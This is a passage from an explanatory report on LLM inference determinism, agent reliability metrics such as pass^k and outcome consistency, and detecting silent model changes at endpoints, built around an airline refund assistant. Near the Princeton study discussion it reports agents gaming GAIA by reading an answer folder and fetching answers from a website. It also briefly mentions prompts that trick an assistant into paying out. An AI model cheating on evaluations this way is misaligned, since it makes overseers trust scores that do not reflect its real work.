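Yuan and colleagues tested two such reasoning models and two that answer more directly, all with 7 or 8 billion weights. They ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 settings, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They repeated the runs in different number formats.

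The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 settings, in percentage points. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition with 30 questions, and MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME, BF16 | AIME, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
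| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The standard deviation of 9.15 points is less alarming than it looks, because each AIME question is worth 3.3 points, so the deviation is less than three questions. The weights and questions were the same each time, and there was no deliberate randomness. The same model's score varied by only about one point on MATH500, which has more questions to average over.

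Even so, three questions out of 30 is a large variation. The percentage of heads in 30 tosses of a fair coin has a standard deviation of 9.1 points, the maximum for 30 independent right-or-wrong results. Twelve settings give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, perhaps to within a fifth, but this model's greedy score evidently varied a lot. If someone had compared it with a rival model using one run each, the choice of hardware could have determined which model scored higher.

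Switching to FP32 removed all the variation in AIME scores. It also removed the variation in reply length, which had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens in BF16 for the less stable reasoning model. A third format, FP16, has 16 bits like BF16 but uses more of them for precision. The variation in FP16 was usually between that of the other two formats, though one reasoning model varied more on AIME in FP16 than in BF16.

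FP32 makes rounding errors much smaller, but the order of addition can still affect the result. On MATH500, the less stable reasoning model's replies diverged between settings for 2.2% of the problems in FP32, compared with over 90% in BF16. But FP32 doubles the memory and time needed, so Yuan's group proposes storing the weights in BF16 and converting them to FP32 just before each calculation. This used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of replies diverged.

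Batch-invariant routines can make replies identical under any load, but only while the hardware and software stay the same. If the provider moves the model to another type of GPU, the replies may change. Higher precision makes such changes rarer but can't rule them out. It is more useful than batch invariance when two companies run the same published weights on different machines.

### A formal definition of deterministic inference

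Inference is running a trained model to get output. Companies had begun to offer "deterministic inference" without a formal definition of what the term requires of a whole serving system. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides one.

Their definition starts with a fixed configuration, which includes the weights, the number formats and everything about the hardware and software that can affect a value. Take any two runs of the server in that configuration, and one request from each, with the same prompt and the same initial random state. Let ℓₖ be the model's scores for the k-th token of the reply in one run and yₖ the token it picks, and let ℓ′ₖ and y′ₖ be the same things in the other run. The system is deterministic if

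ℓₖ = ℓ′ₖ (to the last bit) and yₖ = y′ₖ, for every k that both runs reach

This must hold whatever else the server is doing, even if the two runs have different users, batch sizes and stored data from earlier requests. The definition therefore doesn't count other people's requests as part of the state.

This definition is stricter than comparing replies, since the scores must match even where a small difference wouldn't change the token. That makes testing easier, because a tester can find a difference at any token instead of waiting for a near tie in the scores to change the text. The definition doesn't require the replies to be correct, so the "steady and wrong" refund assistant would satisfy it. Qin and colleagues point out that a program that gave every token a score of zero would satisfy it too.

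vLLM and SGLang, two programs that many companies use to run open models, both have deterministic modes built on batch-invariant routines. Qin's group tested each mode with two attention routines, FlashAttention 3 and Triton. They varied four things that should make no difference:

- the other requests in the batch
- the size of the pieces in which the server reads a long prompt
- whether the server reads a passage as part of a prompt or has just written it
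- whether the server reuses stored calculations from an earlier request that began the same way

With Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four combinations of mode and routine passed every comparison. The fourth, SGLang with Triton, matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between reading and writing a passage, and failed one of the 14 comparisons on reuse. With Google's Gemma3-4B, all four combinations failed in every category. The table shows how many of Gemma3-4B's comparisons matched.

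| Deterministic mode | Other requests | Prompt pieces | Reading or writing | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |

The researchers traced some of the failures to FlashAttention 3, which changed how it calculated depending on the longest text in the batch. A mismatch means that at least one score differed by at least one bit. The reply may well have been the same, and the researchers note that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug. The test prompts were also random strings of tokens rather than realistic passenger messages.

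Both deterministic modes passed Xin and colleagues' tests of batch invariance with Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The results for Gemma probably differ because it has a different design, so whether a mode works depends on the model. It can also depend on the other requests in the batch. SGLang's deterministic mode failed in all 20 of Xin's tests when a request that used random sampling shared a batch with a greedy request or one that used a different sampling method. An airline that switches on a deterministic mode should therefore test it with its own model and settings.

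Qin's group built a serving program, also called Vosti, to meet the definition. It passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The group also has a computer-checked proof that the program's scheduling and stored calculations can't change a result. The proof assumes that the compiler and GPU behave as expected. Vosti runs only on a single GPU, so it can't yet serve the largest models.

### What determinism costs

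A routine that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size can't use the fastest order for each. Three of the groups measured how much the existing deterministic modes slow down the model, then offered faster alternatives. In the table, throughput is the number of tokens the whole server produces per second.

| Measured by | Existing deterministic modes | The group's own system |
|---|---|---|
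| Gond and colleagues | SGLang: 24% to 36% less throughput than standard | LLM-42: cost depends on the share of requests that need determinism |
| Zhao and colleagues | vLLM: up to 74% less throughput than standard | CoRun: 15% to 324% more throughput than vLLM's deterministic mode |
| Xin and colleagues | Both: 1.67 to 10.3 times the standard time per token | Detent: 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time per token |

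These figures aren't directly comparable. A 36% loss of throughput means about 1.6 times as much machine time per token, and a 74% loss means about 3.8 times as much. Xin's times also include waiting, and the largest come from servers so overloaded that the queue kept growing. In two cases where the group kept the queue under control, the deterministic modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent.

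LLM-42 lets the server generate tokens at full speed and checks them afterwards. Every few dozen tokens, it recalculates the latest ones in a block of fixed size, so the order of addition is always the same. If a token comes out differently, the server discards everything after it and continues from the corrected token. LLM-42 checks only the requests that require determinism. In a test with 11 simultaneous requests, one of which required determinism, standard software produced 931 tokens per second, LLM-42 produced 911, and SGLang's deterministic mode produced about 415. SGLang was slower because it had to run all 11 requests through slower routines.

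CoRun keeps the standard routines but makes the batch size constant. It processes each prompt separately, then generates replies in batches of 256, filling any empty places with dummy requests. This suits a busy server, but with only one active request, CoRun was slower than vLLM's deterministic mode when it padded the batch beyond 64 places. The evidence that CoRun is deterministic is limited because the test replies had at most eight tokens. However, Zhao's group compared the probabilities of the chosen tokens as well as the text, and also gives a mathematical argument.

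Many fast routines are already batch-invariant, but the software's choice among them depends on the batch. Detent fixes that choice in advance to suit the expected traffic. If the traffic changes, the settings may no longer suit it, and in the worst case replies took 4.17 times as long as with the right settings.

Xin's group also adapted LLM-42 to its own software for a direct comparison. LLM-42's typical response time was 3.9 to 5.1 times Detent's when every request needed determinism, and 1.15 to 1.20 times Detent's when 2% did. But in bulk processing of long documents, LLM-42 was slightly faster when at most a fifth of requests needed determinism. One of the group's planned checks on its version of LLM-42 failed, and the group replaced the check after seeing the data, so someone independent should repeat the comparison.

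All these measurements come from people promoting an alternative to the existing deterministic modes, but they all indicate that those modes add a lot of overhead and that much of it is avoidable. An airline that wants to replay only its refund decisions could run those requests deterministically and leave questions about baggage to the standard software.

### The case against determinism

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that deterministic inference is the wrong goal, regardless of the resources it takes. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible replies, and a system that always returns the same reply to a prompt hides the others.

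They claim this does harm in four ways. Testers who look at a single greedy reply underestimate both what a model can do and how easily it fails when someone rewords the prompt. Some abilities that emerge as models get larger appear in repeated samples but not in greedy replies. Methods that sample several lines of reasoning and combine the results become less accurate when every line is the same. Safety tests miss rare harmful replies, and any prompt that produces a harmful reply will produce it every time.

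These are good arguments against testing a system with one greedy reply. Suppose a passenger's message is ambiguous, and the refund assistant has a 70% chance of issuing a refund and a 30% chance of issuing a voucher. With greedy decoding, it might issue a refund in every test, and the airline would never learn about the vouchers. If the airline samples 100 replies, about 30 will be vouchers.

But a run can be replayable without everyone getting the same answer. The two sides use different definitions. Joshi and colleagues list the absence of sampling among the requirements for bitwise determinism. Qin and colleagues allow sampling, as long as the same random state leads to the same reply. Under their definition, the airline can draw its 100 replies with 100 different seeds, see the same split between refunds and vouchers, and later reproduce any reply from its seed. Methods that combine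 several lines of reasoning also keep their variety.

Exact replay already works in practice. For each of three models, Xin's group sampled 512 solutions to arithmetic problems at a temperature of 1, then reproduced all of them bit for bit while changing the other requests in the batch.

Variation from server load also doesn't serve the purpose that Joshi's group wants randomness to serve. It affects only near ties, and how often it reverses one depends on traffic, so it doesn't reflect the probabilities that the model assigns. The group distinguishes deliberate sampling from numerical accidents. It prefers stability in the distribution and meaning of replies to identical bits. A system that can replay its runs can have both. The group also accepts that bitwise determinism is valuable for debugging, checking that an update hasn't broken anything, and some scientific audits.

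The worry about harmful prompts is partly right, because a message that tricks the assistant into paying out will keep working if the service uses greedy decoding or the same seed for everyone. The provider can reduce this risk by drawing a new seed for each request and keeping it in a private log. A message that works 5% of the time would then still work 5% of the time when repeated, and an auditor could replay the successful attempts.

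Replaying one seed reveals nothing about the others, so testers still have to measure run-to-run consistency separately.

### Replaying a disputed refund

Suppose the passenger who cancelled after 20 hours receives a voucher and complains. The airline's log contains her message and the assistant's reply, and an auditor runs the message again. If the system can't replay runs, the assistant may offer a refund this time, and the auditor can't tell why. Someone may have edited the log, the provider may have changed the model, or the request may have been processed in a batch with different requests.

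If the system can replay runs, a matching reply is strong evidence that the recorded model produced it from the recorded input. Xin and colleagues note that anyone with the same model, deployment and settings can repeat a request and check the output bit for bit. A mismatch shows that the record is wrong or incomplete, because server load can no longer explain it.

If an assistant always gives the same answer from the same state, an auditor can look for the cause of a decision by changing one detail at a time. Suppose the assistant gave a voucher to a passenger who asked for "money back", but issues a refund when the auditor changes those words to "refund". The wording affected the decision, because the unchanged request would have produced the voucher again. If the assistant samples its replies, the auditor should repeat the comparison with many random seeds, because any edit can change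 the reply when two replies are almost equally likely. These tests don't show what the passenger was owed, which depends on the fare rules.

To make this possible, the airline has to record the full prompt, the random state, the settings, the exact versions of the weights and software, and the type and number of GPUs. With Detent, it would also have to record the choices Detent fixed for that traffic. For an agent, it must also log every result that a tool returned, because the fare table may have changed since.

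The guarantees of both Vosti and Detent apply only within one configuration, so an auditor who investigates two years later may need software and GPUs that the provider has retired. An airline that rents its model can't preserve these itself, so its contract would have to require the provider to keep them or to run the replay on request. The auditor would then have to trust the provider. Xin and colleagues also cite methods that verify a model's output while tolerating small numerical differences. These don't require a bit-for-bit match, so they could let an auditor check the record on different hardware.

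## Does an agent that succeeds once succeed every time?

An auditor can replay one refund from its exact starting state, but the assistant will start from a different state when the next passenger brings the same problem. The random draws, the other requests on the server and perhaps the booking database will have changed. That passenger needs the assistant to behave consistently from run to run, and one successful test is almost no evidence that it does.

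### At least once or every time

Researchers summarise repeated attempts with two measures that have confusingly similar names. If an agent has a chance p of completing a task, and its attempts are independent, then over k attempts

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ (at least one attempt succeeds)

pass^k = pᵏ (every attempt succeeds)

A benchmark's pass@k and pass^k scores are averages over its tasks. With one attempt, both equal ordinary accuracy. With more attempts, pass@k can only rise and pass^k can only fall.

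The table compares system A, which always passes eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two, with system B, which has an 80% chance of passing each task.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |

pass@k suits work in which someone can recognise a success and throw the failures away. A programmer with good tests can let an agent try five times and keep a version that passes. The airline can't issue five refunds and keep the right one. If five passengers make the same request, pass^5 is the chance that all of them get the right result.

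Testers have to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Raising the overall accuracy to the fifth power gives 33% for both systems, which is right for B but far too low for A. A buyer who knows only that an agent is 80% accurate can therefore conclude only that its pass^5 is between 33% and 80%.

The measure is also easy to misread. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports the vendor Toloka's own test of 18 models on routine business tasks. GPT-5.5 at its maximum reasoning effort had the best pass^5, 52%, which means it passed about half of the tasks on all five runs. Toloka describes this as roughly a coin flip, but an agent with an even chance on every task would have a pass^5 of only about 3%.

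### Outcome consistency

pass^k mixes two things, because an agent can score badly either by being erratic or by always failing. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure of how erratic an agent is, whether or not it succeeds. If p̂ᵢ is the share of runs on which an agent passes task i, then over n tasks

outcome consistency = (1/n) Σᵢ (2p̂ᵢ − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if it passes exactly half the time. System A therefore scores 1. System B passed four of its five runs on every task, so it scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36.

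The formula is closely related to the flip rate. Since (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p), and two runs of a task disagree with probability 2p(1 − p),

outcome consistency = 1 − 2 × (flip rate between two identical runs)

where p is the true chance of success. For B, the flip rate is 32% and 1 − 0.64 is 0.36.

An assistant that gives every passenger a voucher scores a perfect 1 for outcome consistency, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy or pass^k. Accuracy limits the flip rate, so an agent with accuracy a has a minimum outcome consistency of (2a − 1)². The minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy and 0.81 at 95%. It also rises as accuracy falls below 50%, because an agent that nearly always fails can't vary much between runs. Rabanser's group describes its metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but this one partly depends on it.

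### What a handful of runs can show

Testers never know p, only that an agent passed c runs out of n. The obvious way to estimate pass^k is to raise c/n to the power k. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, use a counting formula instead:

pass^k ≈ (ways to choose k of the c successes) / (ways to choose k of the n runs)

The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose the refund assistant passes a task in 8 of 10 runs, and the airline wants to know pass^8. There is one way to choose 8 of the 8 successes and 45 ways to choose 8 of the 10 runs, so the counting formula gives 1/45, or 2.2%. Raising 0.8 to the eighth power gives 16.8%.

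The counting formula is unbiased, which means it is right on average over many repetitions of the test. If the assistant's true chance of success is 80%, pass^8 is 16.8%, and the counting formula averages 16.8% over repeated tests of ten runs. The power method averages 28.7%, because a lucky 9 or 10 successes raises its estimate more than an unlucky 6 or 7 lowers it. But the counting formula's estimate for a single task varies widely, from 100% after ten successes to 20% after nine, 2.2% after eight and zero after seven. The airline should therefore average it over many tasks rather than use it to judge a single one.

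Outcome consistency has a bias of its own. An agent that passes a task half the time should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly. The closest result is 3 to 2, which scores 0.04, and sometimes all five runs agree by chance and score 1. The average is 0.2. In general, with K runs,

expected score = true score + (1 − true score) / K

If B really has an 80% chance on every task, a new test with five runs would give it about 0.49 on average, not 0.36. A tester can remove this bias by calculating (K × score − 1) / (K − 1). The correction matters most when comparing studies that used different numbers of runs, because the study with fewer runs will make its agents look more consistent.

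### Paths and costs

An agent can issue the same refund in two runs but take different steps to get there. Rabanser's group calls the similarity of those steps trajectory consistency and measures it in two ways. The first compares the proportions of each action using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance that ranges from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for no overlap. The second compares the order of actions by counting the fewest steps that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one run into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer run. Each score is 1 minus the average distance between pairs of runs.

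Suppose the refund assistant looks up the booking, checks the fare rules, and then pays the refund. The table compares this run with two possible second runs.

| Second run | Mix of actions | Order of actions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare rules, booking, payment | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Booking, payment | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The first variation is harmless because the assistant still makes both checks before it pays. In the second, the assistant skips the fare rules, yet the average is higher because trajectory consistency measures how similar two paths are, regardless of whether the difference between them matters.

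*Resource consistency* measures how much the amount of time, money, model calls or other resources used for a task varies. For each resource, the group divides the standard deviation by the mean. It then averages these ratios and calculates exp(−average). An agent with an average ratio of 0.5 scores exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. An airline could still use such an agent but would find it hard to budget for.

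### The Princeton study

Rabanser's group applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The study appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and used two benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that typically require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code, each with one short correct answer. The group used GAIA's validation set of 165 questions. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer-service clerk, with a simulated customer, a booking database and a list of policies. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. The group used only the 26 airline tasks without known errors.

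The protocol called for five runs of every task, plus runs under three kinds of altered conditions. GPT-4o paraphrased the prompts to imitate the way people type, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. Changes to the environment included renamed fields and different date formats. The group also injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into 20% of tool calls. The environment and fault scores are ratios calculated in the same way as prompt robustness.

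The table shows the range of scores on GAIA, from Princeton University's *Benchmark*, a page of the study's online dashboard.

| Measure | Lowest of 15 | Highest of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Mix of actions | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Order of actions | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Resource consistency | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Robustness to paraphrase | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed environment | 0.91 | 1.00 |
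| Robustness to faults | 0.62 | 1.00 |

With five runs per task, an outcome consistency of 0.84 means that two runs of a task disagree about 10% of the time, and 0.58 means about 26%. The most accurate model on GAIA answered 79.2% of questions correctly and had a consistency of 0.84. The least accurate answered 12.9% correctly and had the same consistency, mainly because it failed so regularly.

Every model repeated its mix of actions more consistently than the order in which it took them. The group calls this a "what but not when" pattern and sees it as a limitation in how agents plan. The measures themselves probably produce some of the gap, because any change in the mix also changes the sequence, while the order can change without affecting the mix.

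The group finds it counterintuitive that models handle technical faults well but paraphrases poorly. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 models scored at least 0.95 for robustness to faults, while only two did for paraphrases. But the fault test may have been easier than it sounds. In the published outline of the code, the software around each tool retries a failed call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, before it returns an error. If the real code works this way, an error reaches the agent in only 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), whereas the paraphrases affected every task.

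### Two years of progress

The group's main finding, that reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months, is clearest on GAIA, where reliability hardly improved. It improved moderately on τ-bench, possibly because τ-bench offers a fixed set of tools, while a GAIA agent can search the web in many ways. GPT-5.5's combined score for outcomes, paths and resources is 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton University's *Agent*.

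Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* averages results from the two benchmarks. Its overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Predictability measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, scores 0.69 overall, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 0.84. Nearly all of the gain comes from predictability, which rose from 0.43 to 0.82. Both models score 0.72 for consistency, although accuracy rose from 16.7% to 71.1%.

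The τ-bench results show that an airline can gain from the newer model even though the consistency scores are equal. The table uses scores from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The last three columns are reconstructed from those scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
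|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 1 to 3 | 7 | 16 to 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 12 or 13 | 6 | 7 or 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 18 or 19 | 5 | 2 or 3 |

The reconstruction is possible because there are few tasks and runs. The three accuracies match 16, 47 and 62 successes out of 78 attempts, or three runs of 26 tasks. Five runs would make 130 attempts, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives any of these percentages. With three runs, each task that the agent solves in some runs but not others lowers outcome consistency by 8/9 of 1/26, or about 0.034, and five, six and seven such tasks give the published scores. So these τ-bench results appear to rest on three runs per task, not the five in the protocol.

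On these figures, about 16 tasks moved from "never" to "always" between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5. That would be a valuable improvement for an airline, but it doesn't raise the outcome consistency score. The number of tasks with mixed results fell only from seven to five, so a larger share of the remaining failures is hard to foresee. Tasks that the model sometimes solved accounted for 13% to 23% of Claude 3 Haiku's failures and 44% to 63% of GPT-5.5's. The newer model fails much less often, but clerks can prevent a smaller share of its failures by taking over the kinds of request it always gets wrong.

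Three models and 26 tasks are too few to establish a trend, and the models would probably fail some of the tasks in the "always" column on a fourth or tenth run. The group found a related pattern across all 15 models, with small models often at least as consistent as large ones. The group attributes this to larger models having more ways to approach a task.

Scores for robustness to paraphrase showed no simple trend either. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 both had a perfect prompt-robustness ratio, while GPT-5.2 had 0.87. Claude 3 Haiku solved so few tasks that paraphrasing the prompts could hardly lower its accuracy.

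### How far to trust these results

The group acknowledges that two benchmarks are a narrow base, and the τ-bench sample is tiny. A single task accounts for the rise in outcome consistency from 0.795 for GPT-5.2 to 0.829 for GPT-5.5.

The group also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and a different one could change the results considerably. According to *HAL*, the same Princeton University team's leaderboard of agents, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench with an updated scaffold built on Anthropic's Claude Code. That result is about accuracy, but a scaffold also determines when an agent retries, what it remembers and how it plans, so it could affect consistency too.

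The models also did not run under the same sampling conditions. The group set the temperature to zero so that any variation would come from other causes, such as server load. Providers don't let users set the temperature of reasoning models, so the group left those at their defaults. The deliberate randomness in their sampling could make these models look less consistent than the others. Only one of the study's five models from 2024 is classed as a reasoning model, compared with four of the seven released since November 2025, so the study may understate how much consistency has improved. But the group also notes that some agents need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy, and would be less consistent at that temperature than these tests suggest.

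The agents' surroundings varied too. GAIA agents searched the live web, where pages and search results can change between runs, and the simulated customer in τ-bench can phrase its replies differently each time. These conditions are realistic, but they make it hard to tell how much of the inconsistency comes from the model.

The formula for outcome consistency has also changed since the preprint. The original version divided an estimate of the variance between runs by p̂(1 − p̂) and subtracted the result from 1. For pass-or-fail results, that estimate always equals K/(K − 1) times p̂(1 − p̂). With five runs, every task with mixed results therefore scored 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the software raised to 0. A task passed four times out of five counted the same as one passed twice. In effect, the score was the share of tasks on which all runs agreed, and system B would have scored 0 instead of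 0.36.

Readers alerted the group to the mistake, and the group explains the correction on its dashboard. An older table, Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA*, appears to use the original formula and shows scores of 0.52 to 0.72, compared with 0.58 to 0.84 now. Some of that difference comes from models the group added and repairs it made to its test software. The main conclusion did not change. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the researchers' announcement of the preprint, had already reported only modest gains in reliability, based on 14 models.

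The corrected formula is still biased upward when there are few runs. The group chose it to describe the runs it had observed, not to estimate an agent's long-run behaviour. But a buyer wants to know about future runs, and with three runs per task, even an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.33 on average.

In one of its software repairs, the group closed off ways for agents to cheat on GAIA. Agents had been able to read a folder containing the correct answers, and some file paths contained the benchmark's name. In many cases, agents had gone directly to a website that hosted a copy of the answers. An agent that looks up the answer every time is both accurate and consistent, so the earlier scores for accuracy and consistency could have been too high.

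The dashboard lists the same 15 models as the final paper. The newest is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. The group had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8.

### Why a second attempt fails

The Princeton study measures inconsistency but does little to separate its causes. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues try to separate them for computer-use agents, which operate ordinary desktop software by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. When Agent S3 running GPT-5 attempted each task in the OSWorld benchmark ten times, it succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks (pass@10) and all ten times on about 36% (pass^10). It therefore completed about 42% of the tasks in some attempts but not all.

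The researchers examined randomness, ambiguous instructions and changes of plan. To remove randomness, they ran three small open models at temperature zero with batch-invariant software. The share of tasks solved on all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5. For a small Qwen model, the share fell from 22.2% to 16.6%, and its ordinary accuracy also fell. Always taking the most probable token can commit a model to a poor choice that sampling would sometimes avoid.

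Even then, results differed between runs. OpenCUA's accuracy was 25.9%, but it solved only 18.0% of tasks every time. If a deterministic agent had seen the same screens on every run, the two figures would have been equal. Something on the screen was probably changing, perhaps how quickly a window loaded. Giving each agent a fixed plan to follow on every run helped Qwen recover, but it made little difference to OpenCUA and erased most of UI-TARS-1.5's gain.

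The researchers tested the other causes on three stronger models. The table shows the share of tasks that each solved on all three runs.

| Model | Original | Cosmetic screen changes | Clearer instructions | Clearer instructions and refined plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 41.6% | 57.6% | 65.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 55.7% | 67.3% | 66.2% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 35.5% | 38.2% | 42.4% |

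Clearer instructions helped most reliably. Many tasks could reasonably be read in several ways, but the marking program accepted only one. An agent that chose a different reading on each run would pass some runs and fail others. The task's author is partly to blame for this apparently erratic behaviour. Similarly, a customer who tells the refund assistant to "cancel my trip" might mean one leg or the whole booking.

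The figures probably overstate how much clearer requests would help in practice. The researchers could see the marking program when they rewrote each instruction, so the new wording specified what the program would check. An airline passenger knows what she wants, but she can't word her request to match a test she hasn't seen.

Plans had mixed effects. The researchers extracted a plan for each task and refined it over two rounds. GPT-5 gained another 7.5 points, a statistically significant improvement. Claude got significantly worse after the first round, then returned to about its starting point after the second. Kimi's gain was significant only after the first round. A fixed plan seems to help when it suits the particular model, and the airline would have to test whether it does.

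In another experiment, agents got help during the task. A simulated user gave feedback after each failure, and the agent could try again up to five times. GPT-5 solved 63.2% of tasks on all three runs when the user explained what was wrong. When the user said only that the attempt had failed, it solved 55.7%, slightly fewer than with clear instructions and no retries. An assistant that asks "Do you mean both flights?" before it acts may therefore gain more than one that just tries again. Some actions, such as sending a refund to the wrong card, are also hard to retry.

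The study doesn't estimate how much each cause contributes to the total. The randomness tests used small models and the other tests used large ones, so the effect sizes aren't comparable.

Users are another source of variation. *AgentWorld*, a testing system from PayPal (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026), had simulated customers with different personalities bring the same problems to a support agent. On one task, the pass rate was 100% with some personalities and 50% with others. The experiment had only 19 conversations, too few to show which personalities cause failures, but a tester who uses only one polite customer could miss these failures.

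### When variety is useful

Consistency isn't always what people want. Rabanser's group raises this objection to its own work, giving the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time. Varying its approach can also help an agent get past a step that fails. During training, a model has to try different strategies to discover better ones.

The group replies that users can adapt the metrics to their purpose by weighting them differently, leaving out those that conflict with their goals, or using a metric to diagnose problems without setting a target for it. For example, it suggests leaving out trajectory consistency for open-ended creative work.

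This answers the objection, but once users choose their own weights, there is no longer one reliability score to compare. On the dashboard's averages, GPT-5.2 scores higher than Claude 3 Haiku, 0.76 to 0.69, when consistency, robustness and predictability count equally. Suppose an airline drops predictability because its clerks check every refund, however confident the assistant says it is. Claude 3 Haiku then scores higher, 0.82 to 0.78, although it solves 17% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 solves 47%. A vendor could also choose the weights that favour its product. Buyers can guard against this by fixing the weights before they see any results and by setting a minimum accuracy that other scores can't offset.

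The refund assistant needs consistent outcomes, because two passengers with the same ticket and the same cancellation time are owed the same refund. Its path can vary, so the airline can let it look up the booking and the fare rules in either order, as long as it does both before it pays. A test of this requirement would catch the run that skipped the fare rules and allow the harmless change of order.

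## How can users tell that the model behind a service has changed?

An auditor needs the provider's help to replay a disputed refund, but the airline's engineers usually have to work without that help. They send requests to an *endpoint*, the address at which a provider serves a particular model, and have to work out from the replies whether the assistant still runs on the model they tested last month.

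### What can change under the same name

Sometimes a provider replaces the whole model. On 29 January 2026, Together AI, a company that hosts open models, began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has about twice as many weights. Chauvin and colleagues were monitoring the old name and detected the switch. Together AI had listed the switch in a public changelog, but a customer who didn't read it could have kept using the old name without noticing.

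Smaller changes are harder to spot. A provider can round the weights to fewer bits to save money, or send some requests to a cheaper model at busy times. The operator of a service can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. Three times in 2025, xAI's Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt, which the company blamed on rogue employees or bad updates. The hardware can change too. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm at an endpoint run by the host Parasail, whose staff confirmed they had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

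A reseller may also serve its customers a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports tests of three resellers. One sold access to GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, but its answers to mathematics and science questions were statistically distinguishable from those of the official models.

### A test on two samples of replies

Let P be the probability distribution of a model's replies to a prompt when the engineers first tested it, and Q the distribution now. They want to choose between two hypotheses:

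H₀: P = Q for every prompt in the test

H₁: P ≠ Q for at least one prompt

Gao, Liang and Guestrin described the problem this way in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which used one statistical test for several kinds of audit. The engineers can see only samples of replies, not P or Q. Comparing one old reply with one new one can't show whether the model has changed, because random sampling and server load can make replies differ even when the model is the same.

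A *permutation test* shows whether two samples differ by more than chance would explain. Suppose the engineers send one cancellation request ten times in May and ten times in June, and the assistant grants 8 refunds in May and 3 in June. If nothing has changed, it is a matter of chance which replies came in which month. The engineers can therefore pool the 20 replies and consider all 184,756 ways of dividing them into two groups of ten. The p-value is the share of these divisions in which the groups differ by five refunds or more, which is 7.0%. By the usual 5% threshold, the engineers can't reject the hypothesis that nothing has changed, even though the drop from 8 to 3 looks large. With 20 replies a month in the same proportions (16 refunds and then 6), the p-value falls to 0.4%.

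The 5% threshold limits false alarms for a single test. Testing every hour would raise about 438 false alarms a year even if the model never changed, so continuous monitoring needs a stricter rule.

### Repeating a fixed set of tasks

The most familiar method is to run the same benchmark at regular intervals and compare the scores. It requires only the text of the replies and an answer key, and the result is easy to interpret. If an airline sees the share of correct refunds drop from 90% to 80%, it knows that the model now gets 10 more refunds wrong in every 100.

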